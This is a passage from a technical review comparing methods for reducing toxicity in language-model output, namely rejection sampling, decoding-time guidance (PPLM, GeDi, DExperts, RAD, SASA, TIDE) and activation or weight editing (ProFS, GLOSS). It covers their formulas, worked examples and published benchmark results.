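Rejection sampling is a simple way to reach the sharp-cutoff ideal exactly, without training anything or computing $g$. The base model writes a whole continuation, a classifier scores it, and the program discards it and tries again if the text fails. Discarding the failures does not change the relative probabilities of the texts that pass, so the accepted text follows $p^*$.

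Rejection sampling takes extra computing time. On average it takes $1/a$ draws to get an acceptable continuation, which is 2 draws when $a=0.5$ and 100 when $a=0.01$. When Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text from the base model Gemma-2B to contain the word "amazing", it took about 435 draws. They then trained a copy of the model to approximate the filtered distribution and applied rejection sampling to that copy, which reduced the average to about 2.4 draws with only a small distortion. Prompting the model to use the word also made it pass more often, but the texts were less varied and "amazing" tended to appear near the start.

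In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) reduce the waste in rejection sampling by recording failed outputs and never drawing them again, which leaves the distribution exact. They tested this on tasks such as generating molecules. The method would probably help less with toxicity, because there are so many ways to complete an insult that a program would seldom draw the same one twice.

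Welbl and colleagues sampled up to four continuations from their 1.4-billion-parameter model. They stopped at the first that had a toxicity score below 0.01, or kept the lowest-scoring one if none did. They used one classifier to filter and another, Perspective, to evaluate.

| Measure | Ordinary model | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | 0.44 | 0.05 |
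| Human rating, comprehensible | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human rating, consistent with the prompt | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Human rating, grammatical | 0.98 | 0.97 |

This is good evidence that toxicity can fall a lot without obvious damage to fluency. The ratings were already close to their maximum of 1, so subtler damage might not show up in them. The cap of four draws also explains why filtering worked less well on toxic prompts. If only 1% of continuations are acceptable, all four draws will fail 96% of the time.

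### Why real methods cost more

Most other methods avoid the repeated draws by changing the model's predictions during generation or its weights beforehand. They only approximate the result that rejection sampling produces exactly.

Estimates from partial text are one source of error. Some decoding methods, such as *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), train a second model to predict from an unfinished text how it will turn out. Weng and colleagues argue that such a predictor is hard to train well because it has to anticipate what the base model is likely to write next. Other methods estimate $g$ by generating a few trial continuations, which is slow and noisy. Suppose two words are equally safe, each with a 97% chance of a non-toxic ending. In ten trials, a word will get an estimate of 1.0 about 74% of the time and 0.9 or lower the rest of the time, so the method will often favour one of the words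 by chance.

Toxic and harmless text also share most of their vocabulary. One method that Gehman and colleagues tested adds a bonus to each token according to how strongly it is associated with non-toxic text. The bonus is the same in every context, so "idiot" becomes less likely both in an insult and in a discussion of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Weng and colleagues found that classifiers that give each token a fixed weight were clearly less accurate than neural classifiers that read the whole text. Methods that edit a model's internals have a similar problem if the model uses overlapping features for toxic and harmless text.

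Many methods also make changes where none are needed. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested activation steering methods that apply a learned shift regardless of the prompt, in some cases to every token the model writes. A method that moved the model by 0.1 nats at every token would move it by 2 nats over a 20-token continuation, about 40 times what an ordinary prompt requires. Self-debiasing at its strongest setting raised GPT2-XL's loss on Wikipedia text by 0.20 nats per token. The ideal model changes by that much only on prompts where nearly every continuation is toxic.

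Even a perfect method would repeat its classifier's mistakes. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons. Such errors raise the loss more when the cutoff is stricter. For Wikipedia sentences about actors and American ethnic groups, the team calculated an upper limit on how much rejection sampling would add to the loss. With a cutoff of 0.05, the limit was 0.02 to 0.05 nats per token, depending on the group. With a cutoff of 0.01, it was 0.21 to 0.30.

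Average loss can also hide serious errors, because a filter changes the probability of a text only once, however long the text is. If a filter accepts one in 100 million of the texts it flags, it can add at most 18.4 nats to the loss on any text, or 0.04 nats per token over 500 tokens. If it flagged every text about actresses, the model would almost never write one, but the average loss would hardly change.

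## What happens when toxic words are made less likely during generation?

Making toxic words less likely reduces toxicity, sometimes by three-quarters, but usually makes the text less fluent. Decoding methods use a signal that is easier to compute than the exact next-token rule, which nobody can compute. The methods differ in where the signal comes from and how strongly they apply it, and both choices affect how much harmless text they change.

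### PPLM

As a language model reads, it stores vectors for each token, called keys and values. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through these vectors. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced PPLM, which shifts the stored vectors just before the model chooses each new token. A small toxicity classifier reads the model's activations, and its gradient gives the direction in which the vectors would have to move to make the label "non-toxic" more likely. With $H$ for the stored vectors, $\Delta H$ for the shift and $a$ for the label, each step is

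$$\Delta H\leftarrow \Delta H+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\|\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\|^{\gamma}}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method evens out large and small gradients. After three to ten steps, the model predicts the next token from the shifted vectors.

Without a constraint, this procedure soon produces nonsense that scores well. PPLM therefore penalizes KL divergence from the original predictions. It also blends the new distribution $\tilde p$ with the original $p$, sampling in proportion to $\tilde p^{\,\lambda}p^{\,1-\lambda}$ with $\lambda$ between 0.8 and 0.95.

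The exact rule depends on how the whole text will end, but PPLM's classifier uses only the text so far and a rough guess at the next token. The size of the shift depends on hand-picked settings rather than on the chance of a toxic ending.

Early results were mixed. With trigger strings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, PPLM cut the share of toxic samples from 63.6% to 4.6%. With single-word prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". PPLM is also slow, because every token requires several forward and backward passes through the model. In a later test on GPT-2 Large, a 20-token continuation took 25 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for the unmodified model.

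### GeDi

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided the gradients by using a second, smaller language model as a guide. They trained it on comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the label in front of each comment, so that it can predict the next token of either kind of text. Bayes' rule then turns these predictions into a classifier. With $c$ for non-toxic, $\bar c$ for toxic and the two labels equally common, the guide's estimate for a partial text $s$ of $t$ tokens is

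$$P(c\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid c)^{k/t}}{P(s\mid c)^{k/t}+P(s\mid \bar c)^{k/t}}$$

where $k$ is a scale learned in training. The method multiplies the base model's probability for each token $v$ by a power of this estimate:

$$q(v\mid s)\propto p(v\mid s)\,P(c\mid sv)^{\omega}$$

GeDi scores every token in the vocabulary with two passes through the guide model, one per label, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to reread the text with each candidate token added. Krause and colleagues measured 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi, 0.060 with unguided GPT2-XL and 3.116 with PPLM.

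At $\omega=1$, the second formula has the same form as the exact rule, with the guide's estimate in place of $g(sv)$. But the guide's estimate is based on how online comments continue, whereas $g$ describes how the base model would continue. Dividing by $t$ made generation more reliable, and raising the estimate to the power $\omega$ magnifies small differences. If the guide gives one token a 0.9 chance of being non-toxic and another 0.6, the exact rule would favour the first by an extra factor of 1.5. With $\omega=30$, which later researchers used in their toxicity settings, that factor becomes about 190,000. GeDi also removes some low-scoring tokens. Krause and colleagues call these steps heuristics and do not claim that they are optimal.

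Human raters scored 100 samples per model and found that GeDi lowered average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, while linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 4. The models generated these samples by always choosing the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition. In the next experiment, which used random sampling, GeDi more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity.

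### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on online comments. The "expert" learned from about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" from about 160,000 that at least half had. At each step, the method adds the difference between their logits to those of the base model:

$$q(v\mid s)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z+\alpha(z^{+}-z^{-})\big)_v\;\propto\; p(v\mid s)\left(\frac{p^{+}(v\mid s)}{p^{-}(v\mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

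Here $z$, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert, and softmax converts logits into probabilities. $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities. Liu and colleagues set the strength $\alpha$ to 2.

The referee prompt from the previous section, with its three possible next words, shows what one step would do if both helpers were perfect. The expert would predict what the base model would write if only its non-toxic continuations counted, and the anti-expert would do the same for the toxic ones.

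| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | DExperts, $\alpha=1$ | DExperts, $\alpha=2$ | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| paid | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 9.33 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Natural logarithms of the probabilities can serve as logits. The logit for "paid" is −1.61 in the base model, −0.63 in the expert and −2.86 in the anti-expert, so its new logit at $\alpha=2$ is $-1.61+2(-0.63+2.86)$, or about 2.9. The same formula gives −1.2 for "a" and −3.4 for "an". Converting the new logits back into probabilities gives "paid" 98%.

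DExperts would change the model too much even if its expert and anti-expert were perfect. The exact rule multiplies each probability by the change in the *chance* of a non-toxic ending, but the ratio of expert to anti-expert is the change in the *odds*, which is more extreme. DExperts also squares this ratio at $\alpha=2$. This single step moves the model 1.50 nats from its original predictions, whereas the ideal model moves only 1.20 nats over the entire continuation.

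In the table, a perfect expert alone would give the exact answer. The real expert worked poorly alone because it had learned to write like online commenters. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.485, not much below GPT-2's 0.527, and its perplexity was 40.61. Subtracting the anti-expert cancels much of what it shares with the expert, including the style of online comments, and leaves mostly their difference in toxicity.

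As another safeguard, DExperts applies nucleus sampling to the base model's predictions before adding the experts, so tokens that are very unlikely under the base model can't be chosen, however much the expert would raise their probability.

Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but they ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it is slow.

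| Method on GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

DExperts was clearly the best of the group by these scores. Human raters also compared its topicality with that of the other methods. Experts trained from GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity slightly more than larger ones (to 0.302), but perplexity was higher (38.20). With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, DExperts matched GeDi's toxicity. It also reduced the expected maximum toxicity of a small GPT-3 model from 0.525 to 0.293, even though OpenAI's commercial API revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

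### RAD

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, returned to a single scoring model. Their method, RAD, looks at the $k$ most likely next tokens, scores the text as it would read with each one added, and reweights them:

$$q(v\mid s)\propto p(v\mid s)\,e^{\beta\rho(sv)}$$

The reward $\rho$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for less toxic text, and $\beta$ sets its strength. To score unfinished text usefully, Deng and Raffel trained a copy of GPT-2 Small on about two million labelled comments to predict each comment's final label from every partial version. This makes $\rho$ similar to $g$, but as with GeDi, it predicts how a commenter would finish the text rather than how the base model would.

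RAD also amplifies small reward differences between harmless tokens, so much of the change it makes has little to do with avoiding abuse. Suppose two tokens have rewards of 0.95 and 0.90. If these were the true chances of a non-toxic ending, the exact rule would favour the first by a factor of 1.06. RAD favours it by a factor of 1.6 at $\beta=10$ and 148 at $\beta=100$, and it does so again at every token.

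On GPT-2 Large with non-toxic prompts and $k=20$, increasing the strength $\beta$ gave diminishing returns. Expected maximum toxicity started at 0.384 and perplexity at 11.31. At $\beta=100$, toxicity was 0.148 and perplexity 13.70. Tripling $\beta$ to 300 lowered toxicity only to 0.099, while perplexity rose to 19.97.

Deng and Raffel concluded that RAD beat every earlier decoding method, but their perplexity comparison is unreliable. Their perplexities for DExperts (32.41) and GeDi (60.03) match those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where unmodified GPT-2 Large scored 25.45. In Deng and Raffel's own runs, the same unmodified model scored 11.31. RAD also benefited from choosing among only $k=20$ tokens. When they raised $k$ to 50 at $\beta=100$, toxicity hardly changed (0.146), but perplexity rose from 13.70 to 18.97. The toxicity comparison is sounder because they rescored most of the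 older outputs with the current version of Perspective, whose scores drift over time.

RAD's practical advantage is that it adds little computation to larger models. Deng and Raffel estimate that it more than triples the computation for GPT-2 Large but adds only about 3% for LLaMA 65B, since the scoring model stays the same size. At $\beta=100$, it reduced LLaMA 65B's expected maximum toxicity from 0.337 to 0.232 and raised perplexity from 10.42 to 12.27. The effect was smaller than on GPT-2, perhaps because LLaMA divides text into different tokens from those the scoring model was trained on.

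### SASA

A base model's own activations contain information about toxicity, so a separate scoring model may be unnecessary. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, ran about two million labelled comments through the model they wanted to detoxify and recorded its activations at the last token of each. They then calculated the average for non-toxic comments ($\mu_1$), the average for toxic ones ($\mu_2$) and the spread that both groups share ($\Sigma$). From these they drew a flat boundary between a toxic and a non-toxic region. The margin of a candidate token $v$ is the signed distance from that boundary to the activation $e(sv)$ that the text would have with $v$ added:

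$$m(v)=\frac{w^{\top}\big(e(sv)-b\big)}{\|w\|},\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

A positive margin means that the text is on the non-toxic side. SASA converts the margins into shares $\pi(v)$ that add up to 1 over the candidate tokens, and uses them where RAD uses its rewards:

$$\pi(v)=\frac{e^{m(v)}}{\sum_u e^{m(u)}},\qquad q(v\mid s)\propto p(v\mid s)\,e^{\beta\pi(v)}$$

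Ko and colleagues prove that this $q$ is the best compromise between a high average $\pi$ and a low KL divergence from the base model. The proof covers one token at a time, so it does not show that choosing each token this way gives the best whole text. It also takes $\pi$ as given and does not show that $\pi$ reflects the chance of a non-toxic ending.

On the challenging prompts, SASA at $\beta=500$ lowered the expected maximum toxicity of the base model Llama-2-7B from 0.87 to 0.426, while perplexity rose from 5.28 to 7.20. RAD reached 0.481 at a perplexity of 7.33, so SASA did slightly better on both measures. RAD did better on non-toxic prompts. For GPT-2 Large at a perplexity of about 10, toxicity was 0.114 with RAD and 0.191 with SASA.

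Ko and colleagues also combined SASA with a ban on 403 words. Toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7, probably because a word filter acts too late.

### TIDE

TIDE, a method Saglam and Kalogerias presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, changes the prompt instead of adjusting the next-token probabilities. A language model represents each input token as a vector, called an embedding, which doesn't have to match a real word exactly. TIDE makes small changes to the prompt's embeddings until the model's continuation becomes less toxic.

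Let $X$ be the embeddings of the prompt, $f(X)$ the continuation and $\Phi(X)=h(f(X))$ its toxicity score. Nobody outside Google can calculate a gradient through Perspective, so TIDE estimates one by trial and error. It adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings, generates a continuation, scores it, and repeats this $N$ times:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i,\qquad X\leftarrow X-\eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|}$$

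TIDE moves the embeddings away from noise that raised the score and toward noise that lowered it. The constant $\mu$ sets the size of the noise, and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. TIDE stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds. It also requires the altered embeddings to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with the originals, a loose limit that allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. Even so, when Saglam and Kalogerias converted the altered embeddings back into text, they always recovered the original prompt.

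TIDE slightly distorts the prompt and then samples from the model normally. It isn't designed to follow the exact rule, so two harmless continuations may not keep their relative probabilities. In the published procedure, the stopping test comes after the first update, so TIDE alters every prompt at least once, even if the original continuation was harmless.

Saglam and Kalogerias reran the older methods on GPT-2 Large under identical conditions, which makes theirs the most useful comparison available. They generated three continuations of each of the 1,199 challenging prompts at a temperature of 0.1. One of their baselines, DeStein, is an activation steering method.

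| Method on GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA, $\beta=100$ | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, $\beta=50$ | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |
| RAD, $\beta=100$ | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |

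The old ranking no longer holds. DExperts, which clearly performed best in 2021, barely reduces toxicity here, and GeDi does worse than RAD on every measure. TIDE has about the same perplexity as RAD at $\beta=50$ but lower toxicity. DeStein and the stronger RAD setting have lower expected maximum toxicity than TIDE, but they reduce fluency considerably more.

The next table compares TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity, for three newer base models. Each cell gives expected maximum toxicity, then perplexity. Perplexity is measured with a larger model from the same family as each base model, so it is comparable only within a row.

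| Model | Unmodified | RAD | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 / 3.54 | 0.194 / 5.19 ($\beta=75$) | 0.184 / 5.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 / 4.28 | 0.275 / 4.41 ($\beta=10$) | 0.144 / 4.20 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 / 3.36 | 0.206 / 4.31 ($\beta=50$) | 0.151 / 4.57 |

TIDE does best on Qwen, where it more than halves toxicity without raising perplexity. On Llama, it barely beats RAD when we measure toxicity by the worst of the three continuations. If we average the three instead, RAD has the lower toxicity on Llama, at 0.150 against 0.164 for TIDE.

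### Why SASA fails at low temperature

SASA hardly changed GPT-2's output in these runs, even at $\beta=500$, where expected maximum toxicity was still 0.557. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the temperature of 0.1, at which the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and SASA's adjustments are too small to shift that probability.

Lowering the temperature before applying SASA can leave a toxic token far more likely than a harmless one. Suppose the toxic token has a probability of 0.6 and the harmless one 0.3. The toxic token is twice as likely at temperature 1, but $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely at temperature 0.1. SASA's shares $\pi(v)$ add up to 1 over all the candidates, so the gap between any two is usually small. If the harmless token has a share of 0.03 and the toxic one 0.01, then at $\beta=100$ SASA raises the harmless token's probability relative to the toxic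 one's by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4. At temperature 1, that makes the harmless token nearly four times as likely as the toxic one. If the temperature has already been lowered to 0.1, the toxic token is still about 140 times as likely as the harmless one.

RAD avoids this problem because its rewards don't have to share a fixed total. At $\beta=100$, a difference of 0.2 between two rewards gives a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, which is more than enough to reverse the order.

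Temperature is not the only factor, however. When Saglam and Kalogerias raised it to 1, SASA at $\beta=100$ cut GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.448, but Qwen3-4B's still barely fell, from 0.589 to 0.558. RAD was also much weaker on Qwen than on GPT-2 at that temperature, so these methods may need retuning for each model.

The DExperts result is harder to explain. DExperts can only reweight the tokens that nucleus sampling keeps, and at temperature 0.1 a single token often holds more than 90% of the probability. If the program lowered the temperature before nucleus sampling, that token would often have been the only one left, and DExperts could not have changed the output. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

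### Is TIDE's trade-off really better?

Saglam and Kalogerias say that TIDE consistently balances toxicity and fluency better than the alternatives. One reason for doubt is that TIDE uses Perspective scores during generation and is then evaluated with Perspective, whereas RAD relies on a small scoring model trained on old comments. TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 is unsurprising, because TIDE makes repeated attempts until a continuation scores below the 0.5 cutoff used to calculate that probability.

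As a check, the same continuations were rescored with Detoxify, which TIDE had not used. The table shows how much lower TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was than RAD's at a similar perplexity.

| Model | TIDE's lead, Perspective | TIDE's lead, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.053 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.131 | 0.146 |

TIDE stays ahead on all four models, but its lead is very small on GPT-2 (0.114 against 0.121 for RAD), and the methods are effectively tied on Llama. TIDE keeps its full advantage only on Qwen, where the RAD setting was the weakest one tested.

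TIDE is also slower than RAD. It took an average of 9.0 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 1.0 for RAD, and 4.4 seconds on GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.6. Most prompts take less time than this (the median on Llama was 3.3 seconds), but a few slow ones raise the average. But unlike RAD, which needs a trained scoring model, TIDE needs no training.

Generating and scoring text takes up most of TIDE's running time. Each round requires $N+1$ continuations, where $N$ is 8 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama. TIDE averages 3.17 rounds on GPT-2 and 3.15 on Llama, or about 29 and 54 continuations per prompt. Rejection sampling could use the same number of continuations, but the paper does not compare the two methods.

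At temperature 1, rejection sampling would be a strong alternative to TIDE. Even if 80% of the continuations of a prompt were toxic, the chance that all 29 draws would be toxic is about 0.2%, and the accepted text would follow the ideal distribution exactly. At temperature 0.1 it would do worse, because repeated draws are often nearly identical. TIDE's random noise adds some variety. Raising the temperature would also add variety, but would make the text less predictable. Unmodified GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 7.66 at temperature 1, compared with 4.13 at 0.1.

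An equal-budget test should also include random noise without the gradient. A 12-token prompt for GPT-2 Large has 15,360 embedding values, so eight random trials provide very little information about the best direction. If the score varied smoothly, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions would typically be about 0.02, meaning they would be nearly at right angles. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that the estimate is rough but suggest that it is good enough. TIDE may instead succeed largely because it tries many slightly different prompts and stops when one works.

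At temperature 1, too, the texts TIDE reports had probably already passed the Perspective test. In this setting TIDE averages eight scores for each evaluation, so it can use up to about 160 continuations per prompt on GPT-2, and it stops when the average falls below 0.5. It reports no toxic continuations among 25 for each of the 1,199 prompts, whereas newly sampled continuations would almost certainly have included a few.

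The original PPLM paper comes closest to the missing comparison. Dathathri and colleagues tried to give GPT-2's output a particular sentiment, either by shifting its activations or by sampling several ordinary texts and keeping the one their classifier scored highest. Human raters found the right sentiment in 39.6% of the steered texts and 41.5% of the selected ones. They also rated the selected texts more fluent, at 3.65 out of 5 against 2.79. Steering was far better at producing text on a chosen topic, with 46.9% on topic against 15.8%, because GPT-2 rarely produced text on those topics without it. Harmless text is common after most prompts, so detoxification should usually resemble the sentiment task, and steering should have a clear advantage only on prompts where nearly every continuation is toxic.

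## What happens when a model's activations or weights are edited?

Editing a base model's activations or weights can cut the toxicity of its continuations by about half. Perplexity rises modestly if the edit is small and well placed, and severely otherwise. The methods in this section find a direction for toxicity once, in advance, whereas PPLM computes a new shift for every token. Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, and weight editing removes the direction permanently from the weights.

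### Finding a toxicity direction

Each layer of a language model updates every token's hidden state, a vector that often has several thousand entries. If toxic and harmless texts produce hidden states in different regions, a direction leads from one region to the other.

The simplest way to find it is a difference of means. Researchers run toxic and non-toxic examples through the model, average the hidden states of each group at some layer, and subtract:

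$$v=\mu_{\text{non-toxic}}-\mu_{\text{toxic}}$$

The choice of examples matters a great deal, because the direction contains every difference between the two groups. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 Small continue the first halves of toxic comments. A direction based on non-toxic comments lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive, while one based on "loving" text written by GPT-3.5 lowered toxicity further but made the text more positive.

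Hidden states share a large common offset, so averages for different texts look alike unless that offset is subtracted. In Jorgensen and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 XL, the raw averages for fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories all pointed to the same words, including "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average for ordinary training text, the fantasy direction pointed to "enchanted" and the science-fiction one to "interstellar".

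The contrast can also come from prompting. Saglam and Kalogerias describe a family of methods that find the direction using toxicity-inducing prompts, including toxification reversal (Leong and colleagues, 2023) and DeStein. These methods resemble self-debiasing but work on activations.

A second technique is the linear probe, a small classifier that estimates from a hidden state $h$ whether the text is toxic:

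$$P(\text{toxic}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

Training the probe sets its weights $w$ and constant $b$, and $w$ is then used as the direction. The probe learns what predicts toxicity, which may differ from what causes the model to write toxic text.

Singular value decomposition can find several directions at once. It starts from pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not. Researchers subtract the activations within each pair, stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $T$, centre it and factorise it:

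$$T=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The first columns of $V$ are the directions that account for most of the variation among the differences. One might correspond to swearing and another to sexual content. Other methods learn the shift by training, as LinEAS does, or take a direction from a sparse autoencoder's learned features.

### Adding the direction or projecting it out

Activation steering adds a multiple of $v$ to the hidden state at one or more layers, where $\alpha$ sets the strength:

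$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

A weight edit removes the directions instead. Let $W$ be the matrix that produces the output of one part of a layer, and let $u_1,\dots,u_r$ be toxicity directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The edit is

$$W\leftarrow\Big(I-\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_iu_i^{\top}\Big)W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. From then on, that part of the layer cannot write anything along those directions. Generation takes no longer than before, because the edit happens only once.

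Both operations can disturb features unrelated to abuse. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for hostility and the second for informality. Toxic training comments average (2, 1) and non-toxic ones (0, 0), because people who insult each other online also tend to write informally. The difference of means is then $v=(-2,-1)$, and the direction to project out is $u=(2,1)/\sqrt5$.

| Text | Original | After adding $v$ | After projection |
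|---|---|---|---|
| Typical insult | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Friendly message to a mate | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Neutral report | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) |

Both edits have the intended effect on the insult, but the shift also removes all the informality from the friendly message and moves the neutral report to a point where none of the training comments were. Doubling $\alpha$ would move it twice as far, and the later layers would receive inputs unlike any in their training. Projection has milder side effects here because it removes only what a text already has along the direction. It leaves the neutral report unchanged but still removes a fifth of the friendly message's informality.

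### Where does toxicity sit?

A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The output of the feed-forward network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in the weights, known as value vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

The coefficients $m_i(x)$ depend on the text so far. Researchers can interpret a value vector by checking which tokens it makes more likely. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a probe to identify toxic value vectors in GPT-2. They concluded that preference training with DPO leaves these vectors in place and makes the model bypass them.

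*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set the coefficients of the 500 most toxic vectors to zero in two small base models. This lowered the Detoxify score of the first 10 tokens after each challenging prompt by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which suggests that the toxicity did not come mainly from those vectors.

Their explanation is that a vector's coefficient can be negative. A vector that promotes harmless word fragments when its coefficient is positive may promote swear words when the coefficient is negative, so the remaining "non-toxic" vectors can add up to toxic output.

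The experiment is strong evidence against deletion as a remedy, but it only weakly supports this explanation. GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 value vectors, and the experiment deleted roughly half a percent of them. Ordinary toxic vectors further down the ranking could have made up for their loss.

ProFS (Uppaal and colleagues, 2025) removes a subspace (a set of directions) rather than individual vectors. It finds the directions at each layer using singular value decomposition, then projects them out of that layer's weights. Duan and colleagues object that many layers express toxicity too weakly for this to work with a few hundred sentence pairs. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the main directions at layers 21 and 22 pointed to swear words, but the one at the first layer pointed to words such as "selected" and "message", and the one at the last layer to "Conference" and "Broadcasting".

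Their own method, GLOSS, assumes that the layers share one toxic subspace. It has four steps:

1. Find candidate directions at every layer, as ProFS does.
2. Score each candidate by how many of its top tokens are on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the candidates that score well above average, and compress them into a few directions. The larger models needed between 5 and 14, out of 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions.
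4. Project these same directions out of the feed-forward weights across a range of layers.

The evidence that the layers share the subspace is mixed. In one test, the team took a direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100 and added it to average activations at the first and last layers. The top tokens became swear words, which the team took as strong evidence of sharing. But the test uses the same linear map to convert vectors to tokens at every layer, so a large enough multiple of a swear-word direction will produce swear words at any layer, whether or not that layer uses the direction. In a comparison of the layers' own directions, some neighbouring layers had almost identical directions, while others differed.

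The scoring step helps. Without it, Qwen3-8B-Base had a toxicity of 0.298 instead of 0.253 and a perplexity of 15.24 instead of 11.38. This supports discarding noisy directions, but a version of ProFS that also discarded them might work just as well.

### What removing the subspace costs

Duan and colleagues tested six larger base models. Toxicity is again the Detoxify score of 10-token continuations of the challenging prompts. Perplexity measures how well the edited model predicts real Wikipedia text.

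The other two measures have misleading names. "Fluency" is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when a text repeats itself, so varied nonsense would score well. "Consistency" compares the vocabulary of the output with that of a Wikipedia text on the prompt's subject. Each cell lists the values for the unmodified model, ProFS and GLOSS, in that order.

| Base model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency | Consistency |
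|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 / 0.277 / 0.262 | 11.85 / 14.67 / 14.03 | 5.22 / 4.30 / 4.89 | 0.414 / 0.341 / 0.387 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 0.317 / 0.253 | 10.60 / 12.47 / 11.38 | 5.41 / 5.25 / 5.35 | 0.436 / 0.412 / 0.417 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 0.227 / 0.214 | 9.67 / 10.75 / 10.14 | 5.59 / 4.72 / 5.42 | 0.486 / 0.362 / 0.378 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 / 0.374 / 0.283 | 13.24 / 14.53 / 14.27 | 5.10 / 4.33 / 4.98 | 0.387 / 0.345 / 0.377 |
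| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.427 / 0.296 / 0.245 | 9.71 / 11.59 / 11.16 | 5.44 / 4.24 / 5.17 | 0.389 / 0.325 / 0.339 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.424 / 0.231 / 0.228 | 15.76 / 18.76 / 17.37 | 5.40 / 4.22 / 4.94 | 0.364 / 0.311 / 0.358 |

GLOSS does better than ProFS in every comparison and lowers toxicity by 38% to 54%. In nats per token, perplexity rises by between 0.05 (Qwen3-14B) and 0.17 (Qwen3-4B). Almost all Wikipedia text is harmless, so an ideally detoxified model's perplexity on it would barely rise.

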